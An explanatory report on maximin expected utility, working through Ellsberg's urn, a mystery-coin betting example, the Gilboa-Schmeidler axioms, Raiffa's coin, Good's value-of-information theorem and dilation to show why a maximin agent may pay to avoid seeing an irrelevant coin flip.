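# Maximin expected utility and the coin flip the agent would rather not see

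## What is maximin expected utility?

Maximin expected utility is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser does not know the relevant probabilities. An agent who follows it keeps a whole set of probabilities that it treats as possible, instead of settling on one. It works out each option's average payoff under every probability in the set, then takes the option whose lowest average is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald defended a close relative of the rule in 1950, and the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its standard axioms in the 1980s. The rule has an awkward consequence when information arrives partway through a decision, because the agent may pay to avoid seeing the result of a fair coin flip that determines which of two bets it will be offered.

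The older rule, which most economists take for granted, is to maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Calculating it requires one definite probability for everything that matters. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet certain plausible conditions will act as if it had such a probability, even if it was not given one. People who think a rational agent should represent all its uncertainty with a single probability are called Bayesians, and so are agents who do this.

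### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can deduce the probabilities, as with dice, or estimate them from past frequencies, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty, they can do neither. John Maynard Keynes similarly contrasted roulette with the price of copper twenty years ahead.

Scholars disagree about what Knight thought people do when they lack a basis for probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point to passages where he wrote that people form an estimate anyway and treat it like any other probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes him to have held that subjective probabilities cannot solve the problem. Whoever is right, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, observe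 that economists now use "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" interchangeably for the case of unknown probabilities. In this report, an agent has Knightian uncertainty about an event when it has no single probability for the event, only a range or set of them. Sunstein calls the uncertainty "bounded" when the probability lies within known limits and "pure" when it could be anything.

Gilboa and Marinacci illustrate the bounded kind with John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. He looks up his chance of developing heart disease within ten years on five medical websites. Two give 25 per cent, and the others give 27, 50 and 53. A Bayesian would tell John to form his own probability and act on it. But the Bayesian axioms require only that he have a probability, not any particular one, and Gilboa and Marinacci ask why it would be rational to base a serious decision on a number he has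 picked arbitrarily. The objection has less force when the evidence is symmetrical, which John's is not. If nothing favours heads over tails, one half is hardly an arbitrary choice, and a Bayesian can reasonably insist on it.

### The rule

Write C for the agent's set of priors, that is, all the probability distributions it treats as possible. An option f yields some outcome in each possible state of the world s, and u measures how good that outcome is for the agent. The value of f is then

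V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. The agent chooses the f with the highest V(f). If C has only one member, there is nothing to minimise over and the rule reduces to expected utility. Other names for the same rule include MMEU, MEU, maxmin and Gamma-maximin.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) take C to be closed and convex. Roughly, this means that C includes its boundary and every weighted average of two of its members. Including the averages doesn't change the minimum, because an average of two numbers is never lower than both. So for a coin whose chance of heads lies in some interval, the agent only has to check the two ends.

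From here on, one cent is one unit of utility, whether the agent gains it or loses it. Otherwise an ordinary dislike of risk, rather than the set of priors, could explain some of the refusals below.

### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) contains the example that made economists take such rules seriously. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball. The agent first chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. It then chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow.

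Most people take red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. No single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers red to black must think red is more likely. The second pair of bets adds yellow to each of the first two bets, which raises their expected utility equally, so an agent who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must think black is more likely than red.

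A maximin agent can have this pattern of preferences. If the $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a bet under any prior is its probability of winning. Every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning across the set | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|
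| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, because the bets are worth 1/3 and 0, and prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, because those are worth 2/3 and 1/3. It values the bet on black as if none of the 60 balls were black, and the bet on red-or-yellow as if all 60 were. The prior that determines the value therefore changes with the bet, rather than being a single pessimistic view of the urn, and most of the rule's peculiarities follow from this.

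Machina and Siniscalchi note that with so wide a set, red-or-yellow is oddly worth no more than red alone, even though it pays whenever red does and also pays on yellow. A smaller set avoids this and still produces the pattern, as long as black's probability can fall both below and above 1/3. Ellsberg himself had proposed a less pessimistic rule of this kind. The agent forms a best estimate of the probabilities, weights it by its confidence, and gives the remaining weight to the worst of the distributions it cannot rule out. If its best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely, and it is half confident in that, black is worth 1/6 and red-or-yellow 1/2. The agent still chooses red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Formally, this is maximin expected utility with a set of priors shrunk towards the estimate.

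### The mystery coin

An example from online debate about the rule uses two bets. The agent knows only that the mystery coin's probability of landing heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Under Ellsberg's softer rule, this range represents someone who estimates that the coin is fair, is 80 per cent confident in that estimate and can otherwise rule nothing out.

Bet 1 costs 50 cents and returns $1.10 if the coin lands heads. Bet 2 costs the same and returns $1.10 if it lands tails. The expected value of bet 1 is 1.1p − 0.5 dollars, which is a loss of 6 cents at p = 0.4 and a gain of 16 cents at p = 0.6. The expected value of bet 2 is 1.1(1 − p) − 0.5 dollars, which is a gain of 16 cents at p = 0.4 and a loss of 6 cents at p = 0.6. Refusing a bet is worth zero, which is better than either bet's worst case, so an agent who is offered either bet by itself refuses it.

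The agent accepts the two bets if they are offered together. It pays a dollar, exactly one of the bets wins, and it gains 10 cents whatever the value of p. A combination of bets whose expected value does not depend on the unknown probability is a hedge, and a maximin agent values a hedge at more than the sum of its parts. Here each bet is worth minus 6 cents alone, but together they are worth plus 10 cents. For a Bayesian, the value of the package is always the sum of the values of the two bets.

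A Bayesian could not copy these refusals either, as long as being offered a bet gives it no information about how the coin will land. Bet 1 is worth taking whenever p is above 5/11 (about 0.455), and bet 2 whenever p is below 6/11 (about 0.545). Every value of p satisfies at least one of these conditions, and values between 5/11 and 6/11 satisfy both. The maximin agent refuses both bets because its interval extends below 5/11 and above 6/11. If it had known that p was between 0.46 and 0.54, it would have accepted either bet.

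For bets on this coin, the rule values a bet at the average of its payoffs on heads and tails, minus a tenth of the gap between them. Bet 1 gains 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, so the average is 5 cents, the gap is $1.10 and the value is 5 − 11 = −6 cents. The two bets together pay 10 cents either way, so there is no gap and their value is 10 cents. The tenth comes from the width of the interval, and a wider interval would mean a larger deduction.

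### The worst probability, not the worst outcome

A cruder rule, called maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. The cruder rule selects B however likely the shooting is. This may be sensible when no one has any idea of the odds. If the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million, Sunstein notes, A might be the better choice, but the cruder rule would still select B.

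Maximin expected utility values a bet at its expected utility under the worst probability in the set. The worst outcome of bet 1 is a loss of 50 cents, but the agent values the bet at minus 6 cents. At a price of 30 cents, the bet is worth 14 cents at p = 0.4, so the agent accepts it, though it may well lose the 30 cents. An agent who looked only at worst outcomes would refuse the bet at any price above zero. That agent would also have no preference among the four bets on Ellsberg's urn, since each can pay nothing.

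Maximin expected utility agrees with plain maximin when the set of priors contains every distribution, including the one that makes the worst outcome certain. With a smaller set, the two rules can disagree, so objections to plain maximin, for instance that its followers would never cross a road, may not apply to maximin expected utility. That depends on how large a set the agent starts with.

### The axioms

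In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a set of axioms about preferences and proved that an agent satisfies them exactly when it follows maximin expected utility. Several of the axioms are the usual ones. The agent can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and it never ranks one option below another that is no better in any state. The axioms differ from the usual ones in how they treat mixtures. In each state of the world, a half-and-half mixture of two bets gives the agent an even chance of one bet's payoff or the other's.

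Expected utility theory requires independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. The rationale is that h is common to both mixtures and so cannot matter. A maximin agent with the mystery coin violates this requirement. It prefers not betting, worth 0, to bet 1, worth minus 6 cents. But when each is mixed half-and-half with bet 2, the preference reverses. Not betting mixed with bet 2 is worth minus 3 cents, while bet 1 mixed with bet 2 is worth plus 5 cents at every value of p. This happens because bet 2 hedges bet 1, whereas not betting has no risk to hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom ignores hedging.

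Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with a weaker condition, certainty independence, which makes the same demand only when h is a constant act, an option that yields the same in every state. If not betting and bet 1 are each mixed half-and-half with a sure 20 cents, the mixtures are worth 10 cents and 7 cents, in the same order as before. A sure amount adds the same to the expected value under every prior, so it cannot change which prior is worst. They add that people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than one with an arbitrary gamble, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences.

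Their other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. Full independence would require the mixture to be exactly as good as f and g, but uncertainty aversion allows it to be better. For example, bets 1 and 2 are each worth minus 6 cents, while their half-and-half mixture is worth plus 5 cents. The mixture is worth more because the agent evaluates both halves of it with the same prior, and the prior that is worst for bet 1 is the best for bet 2.

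Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet all these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, C, represent them through the formula above. If the agent is not indifferent between all options, C is unique. To build C from the preferences, they find a probability distribution for each option under which that option's expected utility equals the value the agent puts on it, and every other option's expected utility is at least the value the agent puts on that other option. They then collect these distributions and close the collection under averaging.

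C therefore need not reflect only the agent's evidence. Machina and Siniscalchi describe an agent who faces Ellsberg's urn, considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible, and gives two-thirds of the weight to the worst prior and one-third to the best. This agent makes the same choices as a maximin agent who is sure that black and yellow each have a probability of at least 2/9, so an observer can't tell from the choices whether an agent is more hopeful or better informed.

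An agent without a single probability might instead give up an axiom other than independence. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) contrasts maximin expected utility with a proposal by the economist Truman Bewley, who kept independence and dropped the requirement that the agent can compare any two options. Bewley's agent leaves its current position only for something better under every prior. With the mystery coin, it too would refuse each bet alone and accept the pair. But if both agents already held bet 1 and could return it for a full refund, the maximin agent would return it, while Bewley's would keep it because returning it would be a mistake if p were above 5/11.

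### Choices made over time

An agent that can learn something before choosing needs a plan, a list fixed in advance of what to do after each possible observation. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example based on Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives $100 immediately. If it is not, the agent is told so and bets on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, the plan to bet on black is worth 2/3, because it wins on black or yellow. The plan to bet on red wins on red or yellow and is worth only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

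The agent now learns that the ball is not yellow and has to revise its set of priors. The most common method is prior-by-prior conditioning, which applies Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to each prior separately. Here, the new probability of red is its old probability divided by the combined old probability of red and black. In the updated set, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of black can be as low as 0, so the agent now prefers to bet on red.

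This is a failure of dynamic consistency, which holds when the plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. The failure depends on a further assumption, consequentialism. In the theory of choice over time, unlike in moral philosophy, this means that the agent considers only what can still happen and ignores earlier plans and branches that did not occur. When the agent switches to red, it ignores the $100 it would have received for a yellow ball. That prize had made black the safe choice in advance, because black and yellow together make up a known 60 balls. An agent who still took the lost prize into account could keep to its plan.

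A Bayes decision rule is a plan that maximises expected utility for some single prior. In the urn problem, the plan to bet on black is a Bayes decision rule because it is the best plan for anyone who thinks black is more likely than red. Following a Bayes decision rule is different from using Bayes' theorem, which updates probabilities but doesn't specify how to choose. A maximin agent can correctly apply the theorem to every prior in its set without basing its choices on any single one.

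## What happens when the agent can see the coin?

In the urn problem, the agent abandons its plan after learning a relevant fact, that the ball is not yellow. A maximin agent can also abandon a plan after learning something irrelevant to its uncertainty. The coin problem, from the same online debate as bets 1 and 2, is a simple example.

Someone flips a fair coin, called the selecting coin. If it lands heads, the agent can take only bet 1, which wins if the mystery coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent can take only bet 2, which wins if the mystery coin lands tails. The selecting coin is independent of the mystery coin, so seeing how it landed gives the agent no evidence about p. But it still matters whether the agent decides whether to bet before or after seeing the selecting coin.

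### Answering before the flip

An agent that answers in advance can choose among four plans. The table gives each plan's expected value in cents at the two ends of the range for p.

| Plan | If p = 0.4 | If p = 0.6 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes up | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only bet 1 | −3 | +8 | −3 |
| Accept only bet 2 | +8 | −3 | −3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

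Accepting only one of the bets leaves the agent with no bet half the time, so the plan is worth half as much as the bet. If the agent accepts whichever bet comes up, its expected value in dollars is

½(1.1p − 0.5) + ½(1.1(1 − p) − 0.5) = 0.05,

and p drops out. Put another way, the agent's bet wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for every p. The agent faces an even chance of gaining 60 cents or losing 50, with no Knightian uncertainty about the odds, and the rule tells it to accept. This is the half-and-half mixture of bets 1 and 2 from the discussion of uncertainty aversion, with a real coin doing the mixing.

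### Answering after the flip

If the agent sees the selecting coin first, it still knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, however the coin lands. It therefore values the bet on offer at −6 cents, as before, and refuses. Looking first always leaves it with nothing, compared with the 5 cents it expects if it answers in advance. If it can foresee its own refusals, it will pay up to 5 cents to answer without seeing the coin.

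The two refusals depend on different values of p, 0.4 for bet 1 and 0.6 for bet 2. Before the flip, the agent has to evaluate a whole plan with one value of p at a time, so it cannot use both. After the flip, it evaluates only the bet it faces, so it uses whichever end of the range is worse for that bet. However the coin lands, the chance that the agent's bet will win changes from exactly 0.5 to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

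No Bayesian would pay to avoid seeing the coin. A Bayesian who puts p at one half values either bet at 5 cents, accepts whichever comes up, and doesn't care when it sees the coin. One who puts p at 0.6 wants bet 1 but not bet 2. If it had to accept or reject the bet before seeing the coin, it would pay up to 3 cents to look first, because looking would let it avoid bet 2.

Seeing the coin costs the maximin agent 5 cents in expected value if its range for p extends below 5/11 and above 6/11, because it then refuses both bets. The loss is the same for any such range, even 0 to 1, since accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents at every p. If the range were narrow enough for the agent to accept either bet, looking would cost it nothing.

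Strictly speaking, the agent is paying for a binding answer. If it accepted in advance and could not withdraw, seeing the coin afterwards would not change what it received. But once the selecting coin has landed heads, a commitment to take bet 1 is worth −6 cents to the agent, so it would pay up to 6 cents to get out. Someone could sell it the commitment for almost 5 cents, show it the coin, and then sell it a release for almost 6. The agent would have spent nearly 11 cents and would have no bet. This only works on an agent that does not foresee the second sale. An agent that did would realise the commitment would not last, and would not buy it.

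### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed using a coin against an unknown probability in 1961, in a published reply to Ellsberg. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, restate his argument with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, and the agent knows nothing more about it. The agent bets on white, green or yellow. Someone then draws a ball from each urn, and the agent wins a prize if either ball is the chosen colour.

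A bet on white wins 49 per cent of the time. If a maximin agent considers every mixture of green and yellow possible, it values a bet on either of those colours as if it could not win, so it bets on white. A Bayesian would bet on whichever of green and yellow it thinks is more likely, because its probabilities for the two add up to one, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

Raiffa suggested flipping a fair coin, then betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whether the ball is green or yellow, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent bet on that colour. The chance of winning is therefore 50 per cent whatever the urn holds, which is better than the 49 per cent from betting on white.

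The choice of 49 matters. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, black and yellow together have a known probability of 2/3, so an agent that flips a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3, the same as if it had bet on red.

An online essay, *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, makes Raiffa's point with the mystery coin's range. An event X has a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. A bet on X and a bet against X each win with probability at least 2/5, so the agent is indifferent between them. The agent does strictly better by letting an independent fair coin choose the bet, since the chance of winning is then exactly one half.

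Raiffa used the same arithmetic as the coin problem for a different purpose, to show that even someone who dislikes ambiguity should not bet on white, because flipping a coin to choose between green and yellow is better. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, points out that Raiffa's argument assumes that the agent then makes the bet the coin prescribes. Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent had planned to bet on green, but it has learned nothing about the urn, and if it preferred white to green before the flip, it presumably still does. So it bets on white, and it would have done the same after tails. To keep to the plan, it would have to like green best after heads and yellow best after tails, even though the coin has nothing to do with the urn.

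In Raiffa's problem, a maximin agent cannot both carry out the plan it judged best and avoid changing its mind about the bets because of an unrelated coin. Both demands are reasonable, and Bade notes that a Bayesian can always meet them, since its probabilities for the urn are the same before and after the flip and already support the plan.

Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that, without a way to bind itself, such an agent would want to flip again. After heads it no longer wants to bet on green, but a new flip looks as good as the old one did. The new flip leaves it in the same position, and it might go on like this until it gives up and bets on white. In the coin problem, flipping again doesn't help, because once the selecting coin has landed, only one of the two bets is available. If the agent flipped its own coin to decide whether to take bet 1, it would have an even chance of getting a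 bet it values at −6 cents.

### A biased selecting coin

So far the selecting coin has been fair, and it is worth checking how much depends on that. The calculation is short enough to do here. Suppose the selecting coin leads to bet 1 with a known probability q of at least one half, and otherwise to bet 2. If the agent accepts whichever bet comes up, its expected value in dollars is

q(1.1p − 0.5) + (1 − q)(0.6 − 1.1p).

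Bet 1 is now at least as likely as bet 2, so the worst case is p = 0.4, where bet 1 loses 6 cents on average and bet 2 gains 16. The lowest expected value is therefore 0.16(1 − q) − 0.06q = 0.16 − 0.22q, which is positive only if q is below 8/11, or about 0.73. If q is higher, an agent with only the four plans to choose from would refuse both bets in advance, as it does after the flip, and would have no reason to avoid looking at the coin.

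An agent that can randomise its acceptance can do better by accepting bet 2 whenever it comes up, but accepting bet 1 only with probability (1 − q)/q. It then holds each bet with probability 1 − q and otherwise holds neither, so the dependence on p cancels again. The plan is worth 0.1(1 − q) dollars at every p. No plan has a higher minimum, because at p = 5/11 bet 1 is worth nothing and bet 2, which is worth 10 cents, comes up only with probability 1 − q.

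| Chance that bet 1 comes up (q) | Accept whichever comes up: lowest value | Best randomised plan: lowest value | How often the randomised plan accepts bet 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 cents | 5 cents | always |
| 0.6 | 2.8 cents | 4 cents | 2 times in 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 cents | 3 cents | 3 times in 7 |
| 0.8 | −1.6 cents | 2 cents | 1 time in 4 |
| 0.9 | −3.8 cents | 1 cent | 1 time in 9 |

If both bets are possible, an agent that can commit to a randomised plan will pay not to look, but it will pay less the more lopsided the selecting coin is. The agent must be able to commit because, after the flip, it would still refuse either bet outright.

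The agent also needs to know roughly what q is. Suppose the selecting coin were a second mystery coin, independent of the original, and the agent knew only that its chance of leading to bet 1 was between 0.4 and 0.6. Accepting whichever bet came up would still be worth at least 2.8 cents. If the agent knew nothing about the selecting coin, it would have to consider the case where the coin always leads to bet 1 and p is 0.4, and the value of accepting would fall to −6 cents.

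### Does the uncertainty really cancel?

One participant in the online debate objected that the uncertainty does not cancel, because the bets hedge each other only if the agent holds both. The agent will hold only one, even if it doesn't yet know which.

This point has some merit. An agent that holds both bets gains 10 cents however the mystery coin lands. An agent that accepts whichever bet comes up can still lose 50 cents, and has only exchanged unknown odds for known ones. The four possible results, in cents, are:

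| | Mystery coin lands heads | Mystery coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting coin lands heads (bet 1) | +60 | −50 |
| Selecting coin lands tails (bet 2) | −50 | +60 |

Each column and each row contains a gain and a loss. Within a column, the selecting coin determines which one the agent gets, with even odds, so each column is worth 5 cents. Within a row, the mystery coin determines it, with unknown odds, so each row is worth −6 cents. Kuzmics and colleagues prepared two short videos about Raiffa's problem, both accurate, that differ in the same way. One shows that the agent's chances are 50 per cent whatever the colour of the ball. The other shows that the chances are unknown whatever the result of the coin.

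Which reading of the table should guide the agent depends on when p is set. If the mystery coin's bias was fixed at the factory, p is the same whether the selecting coin lands heads or tails, and accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents for every possible value of p. But suppose someone owns several coins with different biases and picks the mystery coin after seeing how the selecting coin lands. Then p could be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, and accepting whichever bet comes up would be worth −6 cents in the worst case. The agent would refuse in advance as well as afterwards, and so would a Bayesian who was convinced that the owner picked coins this way.

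The objection is therefore right if p can depend on how the selecting coin lands. In the coin problem p cannot, because the agent is uncertain about a single number that is the same for both bets, so the uncertainty cancels, at least before the flip.

A formal theory needs a rule for combining the two coins. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, as if the mystery coin landed first and the selecting coin second. This means reading the table by columns. One of their axioms, monotonicity, requires that an option that is better in every state be better overall. Accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents whether the mystery coin lands heads or tails, and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent has to accept.

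Even then, much depends on what counts as an option. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that no monotone theory lets the agent bet on white if someone offers Raiffa's coin flip as a single choice and will place the resulting bet on the agent's behalf. If the agent can choose only among the three colours, it can bet on white without violating the theory, even if it has a coin of its own.

Other economists have built models in which a coin flip need not be a good hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues mention three, by Seo (2009), Saito (2015), and Ke and Zhang (2020), and Bade summarises how they differ. Seo's model allows randomising to provide no hedge. In the coin problem, such an agent could value the plan "accept whichever bet comes up" at −6 cents, the same as either bet alone.

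Saito's model has a parameter for how valuable the hedge is. A simple way to apply the idea to the coin problem is to give weight d to the 5 cents from reading the table by columns and weight 1 − d to the −6 cents from reading it by rows. The plan is then worth 11d − 6 cents. If d is above 6/11, the agent accepts in advance and would pay up to 11d − 6 cents not to look, which is 2.8 cents when d is 0.8.

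In Ke and Zhang's model, the value of the hedge depends on whether the agent imagines nature settling p before or after the coin flip, which they call subjective timing. If the agent imagines nature settling p after the flip, p could turn out badly for whichever bet the coin selected, so the flip doesn't help.

An agent that sees no value in the hedge refuses it both before and after the flip, so in this problem it never pays money to avoid information. But its preferences are not monotone, because it chooses nothing over a plan that is worth 5 cents however the mystery coin lands. This is hard to defend if p was settled beforehand, because the agent is then allowing for p to be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, which it knows is impossible.

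Raiffa's argument assumes that the agent treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Kuzmics and colleagues regard failing to do so as a mathematical mistake. That is fair when both stages have known odds. When one of them does not, there is no single overall probability to calculate until the agent has decided how to combine the stages, and these models do that in different ways.

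An experimenter can remove much of the doubt by fixing the order of the draw and the toss. Kuzmics and colleagues told participants who could choose the coin flip that the toss would happen only after the balls had been drawn from the urns and everyone had seen them. They argue that, with this order, a bet on white is inconsistent even with the models of Seo, Saito, and Ke and Zhang.

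## Why can free information make a maximin agent worse off?

Free information can't make an agent with a single prior worse off, intuitively because the agent can ignore information it has no use for. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Ramsey had reached the same result decades earlier in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. One step of the proof fails for a maximin agent.

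### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first observe something at no cost. Write P(e) for the probability of observing e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has observed e. An agent that chooses without looking takes the same act whatever e would have been, so the best it can get is

max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e).

The sum is just the ordinary expected utility of a, because averaging an act's expected utilities after each observation gives back its expected utility before. An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each observation, and it expects

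Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e).

For an agent who maximizes expected utility under a single prior, looking before choosing cannot lower expected utility. The act that was best without looking is still available after every observation, and the agent switches only when an observation makes another act better. If there is any chance of that, looking is strictly better.

This is why the Bayesian who puts p at 0.6 would pay up to 3 cents to see the selecting coin.

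Good's conclusion holds only if looking is free and does not affect the events the agent is betting on, and the agent updates by Bayes' theorem and goes on maximising expected utility. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted claim clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. Exceptions include a card player whose opponent notices the peek and someone who learns the ending of a novel. Nothing like this happens in the coin problem. The agent sees the selecting coin for free, that coin has no influence on the mystery coin, and the agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly to every prior in its set.

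### One minimum or several

A Bayesian can value a plan all at once, or value each branch separately and take the average. The answers are the same. For a maximin agent they can differ. Suppose that the priors agree on how likely each observation is, as they do for the selecting coin, and that the plan prescribes act a(e) after observation e. Then

min over priors of Σ P(e) · EU(a(e) | e) ≥ Σ P(e) · min over priors of EU(a(e) | e).

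The left side is what the plan is worth to the agent in advance. The right side is the average of what the prescribed acts will be worth to it once it has looked. On the left, one prior has to serve for all the branches, but on the right each branch gets its own worst prior, and that extra freedom can only bring the total down. The two sides are equal only if a single prior is worst in every branch. (If the priors also disagree about the probabilities of the observations, a similar inequality holds, with the lowest possible average of the branch minima on the right.)

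For the plan of accepting whichever bet comes up, the left side is 5 cents and the right side is −6 cents. Because the agent can refuse the bets after looking and get nothing, looking costs it 5 cents rather than the full 11.

Looking therefore affects a maximin agent in two ways. The agent can choose its act based on what it sees, which can't hurt, but it also takes a separate minimum in each branch, and that never helps. Good's theorem concerns an agent affected only in the first way. In the coin problem, the plan with the highest minimum is to accept after either result, so the maximin agent gains nothing from fitting its act to the result, and only the effect of the separate minimums remains.

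Accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents whatever p is, so even someone who knew p would tell the agent not to look. The loss therefore isn't just a matter of the agent's pessimism.

### Dilation

An event dilates when its range of probabilities widens whichever outcome the agent observes. In the coin problem, the chance that the offered bet wins dilates from exactly one half to anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

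The statistician Peter Walley gave a starker example in 1991, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) repeats. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, the tosses might be certain to match or certain to differ. The chance that the second toss lands heads is one half before the first toss, but could be anything from 0 to 1 after it.

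The coin problem has the same structure. Let r be the chance that Walley's two tosses match. The second toss then lands heads with probability r if the first lands heads, and with probability 1 − r if the first lands tails. If r is restricted to between 0.4 and 0.6, these are the agent's chances of winning the offered bet after each result of the selecting coin.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation directly conflicts with Ramsey's and Good's result, since the agent's probabilities become less precise whatever it learns. Seidenfeld and Wasserman had worked out a year earlier which sets of priors are prone to dilation. We can derive a necessary condition by supposing that the range of probabilities for A widens at both ends when the agent learns whether B happened. If B happened, some prior now gives A a lower probability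 than any prior gave it before, so under that prior B counts against A. If B didn't happen, some prior again gives A a lower probability than any did before, so under that prior B counts in favour of A. The set must therefore contain priors that disagree about whether B makes A more or less likely. If the agent is sure that A and B are independent, learning about B cannot dilate A.

The selecting coin is independent of the mystery coin under every prior, so seeing it leaves the range for "the mystery coin lands heads" at 0.4 to 0.6. But the selecting coin isn't independent of whether the offered bet wins. Heads on the selecting coin makes a win more likely if p is 0.6 and less likely if p is 0.4, and the agent doesn't know p.

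Grünwald and Halpern also give a case in which dilation makes a forecast worse, and a version of it is presented here with an added medical story. Two-thirds of a clinic's patients have a disease. A new test comes back positive or negative, but no one knows how its results relate to the disease. A doctor must say whether a patient has the disease, and loses one point for a wrong answer. Without the test, a maximin doctor always says yes and loses a third of a point on average. Once the doctor has seen the result, the patient's chance of having the disease could be anything from 0 to 1. The doctor then gets the best worst case by flipping a fair coin, which loses half a point on average. The doctor knows before looking that either result will lead to this.

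The doctor's beliefs are not obviously wrong. If no one knows what a positive result means, a patient who tests positive may well belong to a group in which everyone is ill, or to one in which no one is. Grünwald and Halpern accept that dilation can be reasonable in cases like this, and attribute the problem to combining it with a worst-case rule.

### Information worth paying for

A maximin agent will sometimes pay for information. Suppose that only bet 1 is on offer and someone will tell the agent how the mystery coin landed before it decides. Without the tip, the agent refuses the bet and gets nothing. With the tip, it bets only when it is sure to win, so it gains 60 cents with probability p. This is worth at least 24 cents in expectation, so the agent would pay up to 24 cents for the tip. A Bayesian who puts p at 0.6 would pay only up to 20 cents, because it would have taken the bet anyway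 and the tip only saves it from losing when the coin lands tails.

The tip needn't be perfect. If the informant is right 80 per cent of the time, however the coin landed, the plan "bet if the informant says heads" has an expected value of 58p − 10 cents, which is at least 13.2. The agent will also carry out the plan, because even at p = 0.4 hearing "heads" raises the chance of heads to 8/11, well above the 5/11 at which the bet breaks even. Good's argument holds here because p = 0.4 is the worst case both for the whole plan and for the only branch in which the agent bets.

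In the coin problem itself, an agent that could see both coins would accept only winning bets and gain 60 cents half the time. That is worth 30 cents at every p, compared with 5 cents for answering blind and nothing for seeing only the selecting coin. Seeing both coins is therefore worth 25 cents to the agent, but seeing only the selecting coin costs it 5 cents, because it loses the hedge it had when answering blind and still can't tell which bets will win.

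### Should the agent be embarrassed?

Economists have argued about whether this behaviour discredits the rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think it does, and they make the same objection to every theory that treats Ellsberg's choices as a rational dislike of ambiguity. They borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing an explanation that adds no new information. People who judge an event to be less likely than one of its special cases fail the test, because they are embarrassed once they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices should be embarrassed too, once they see what those choices imply over time.

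Their example of information aversion is the earlier urn problem in which a yellow ball always pays, though they label the colours differently. The prize is $10, and the agent can now learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If it chooses without looking, it bets on black, and the combined bet on black and yellow is worth $6.67. If it looks, it will switch to red, and the combined bet on red and yellow is worth only $3.33 before it looks. An agent that foresees the switch will pay up to $3.33 to stay uninformed.

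They write that a statistician who prefers not to look at all the available data should feel rather embarrassed. They find this preference especially strange because economists introduced ambiguity to describe people who lack reliable information, and one would expect such people to want more of it.

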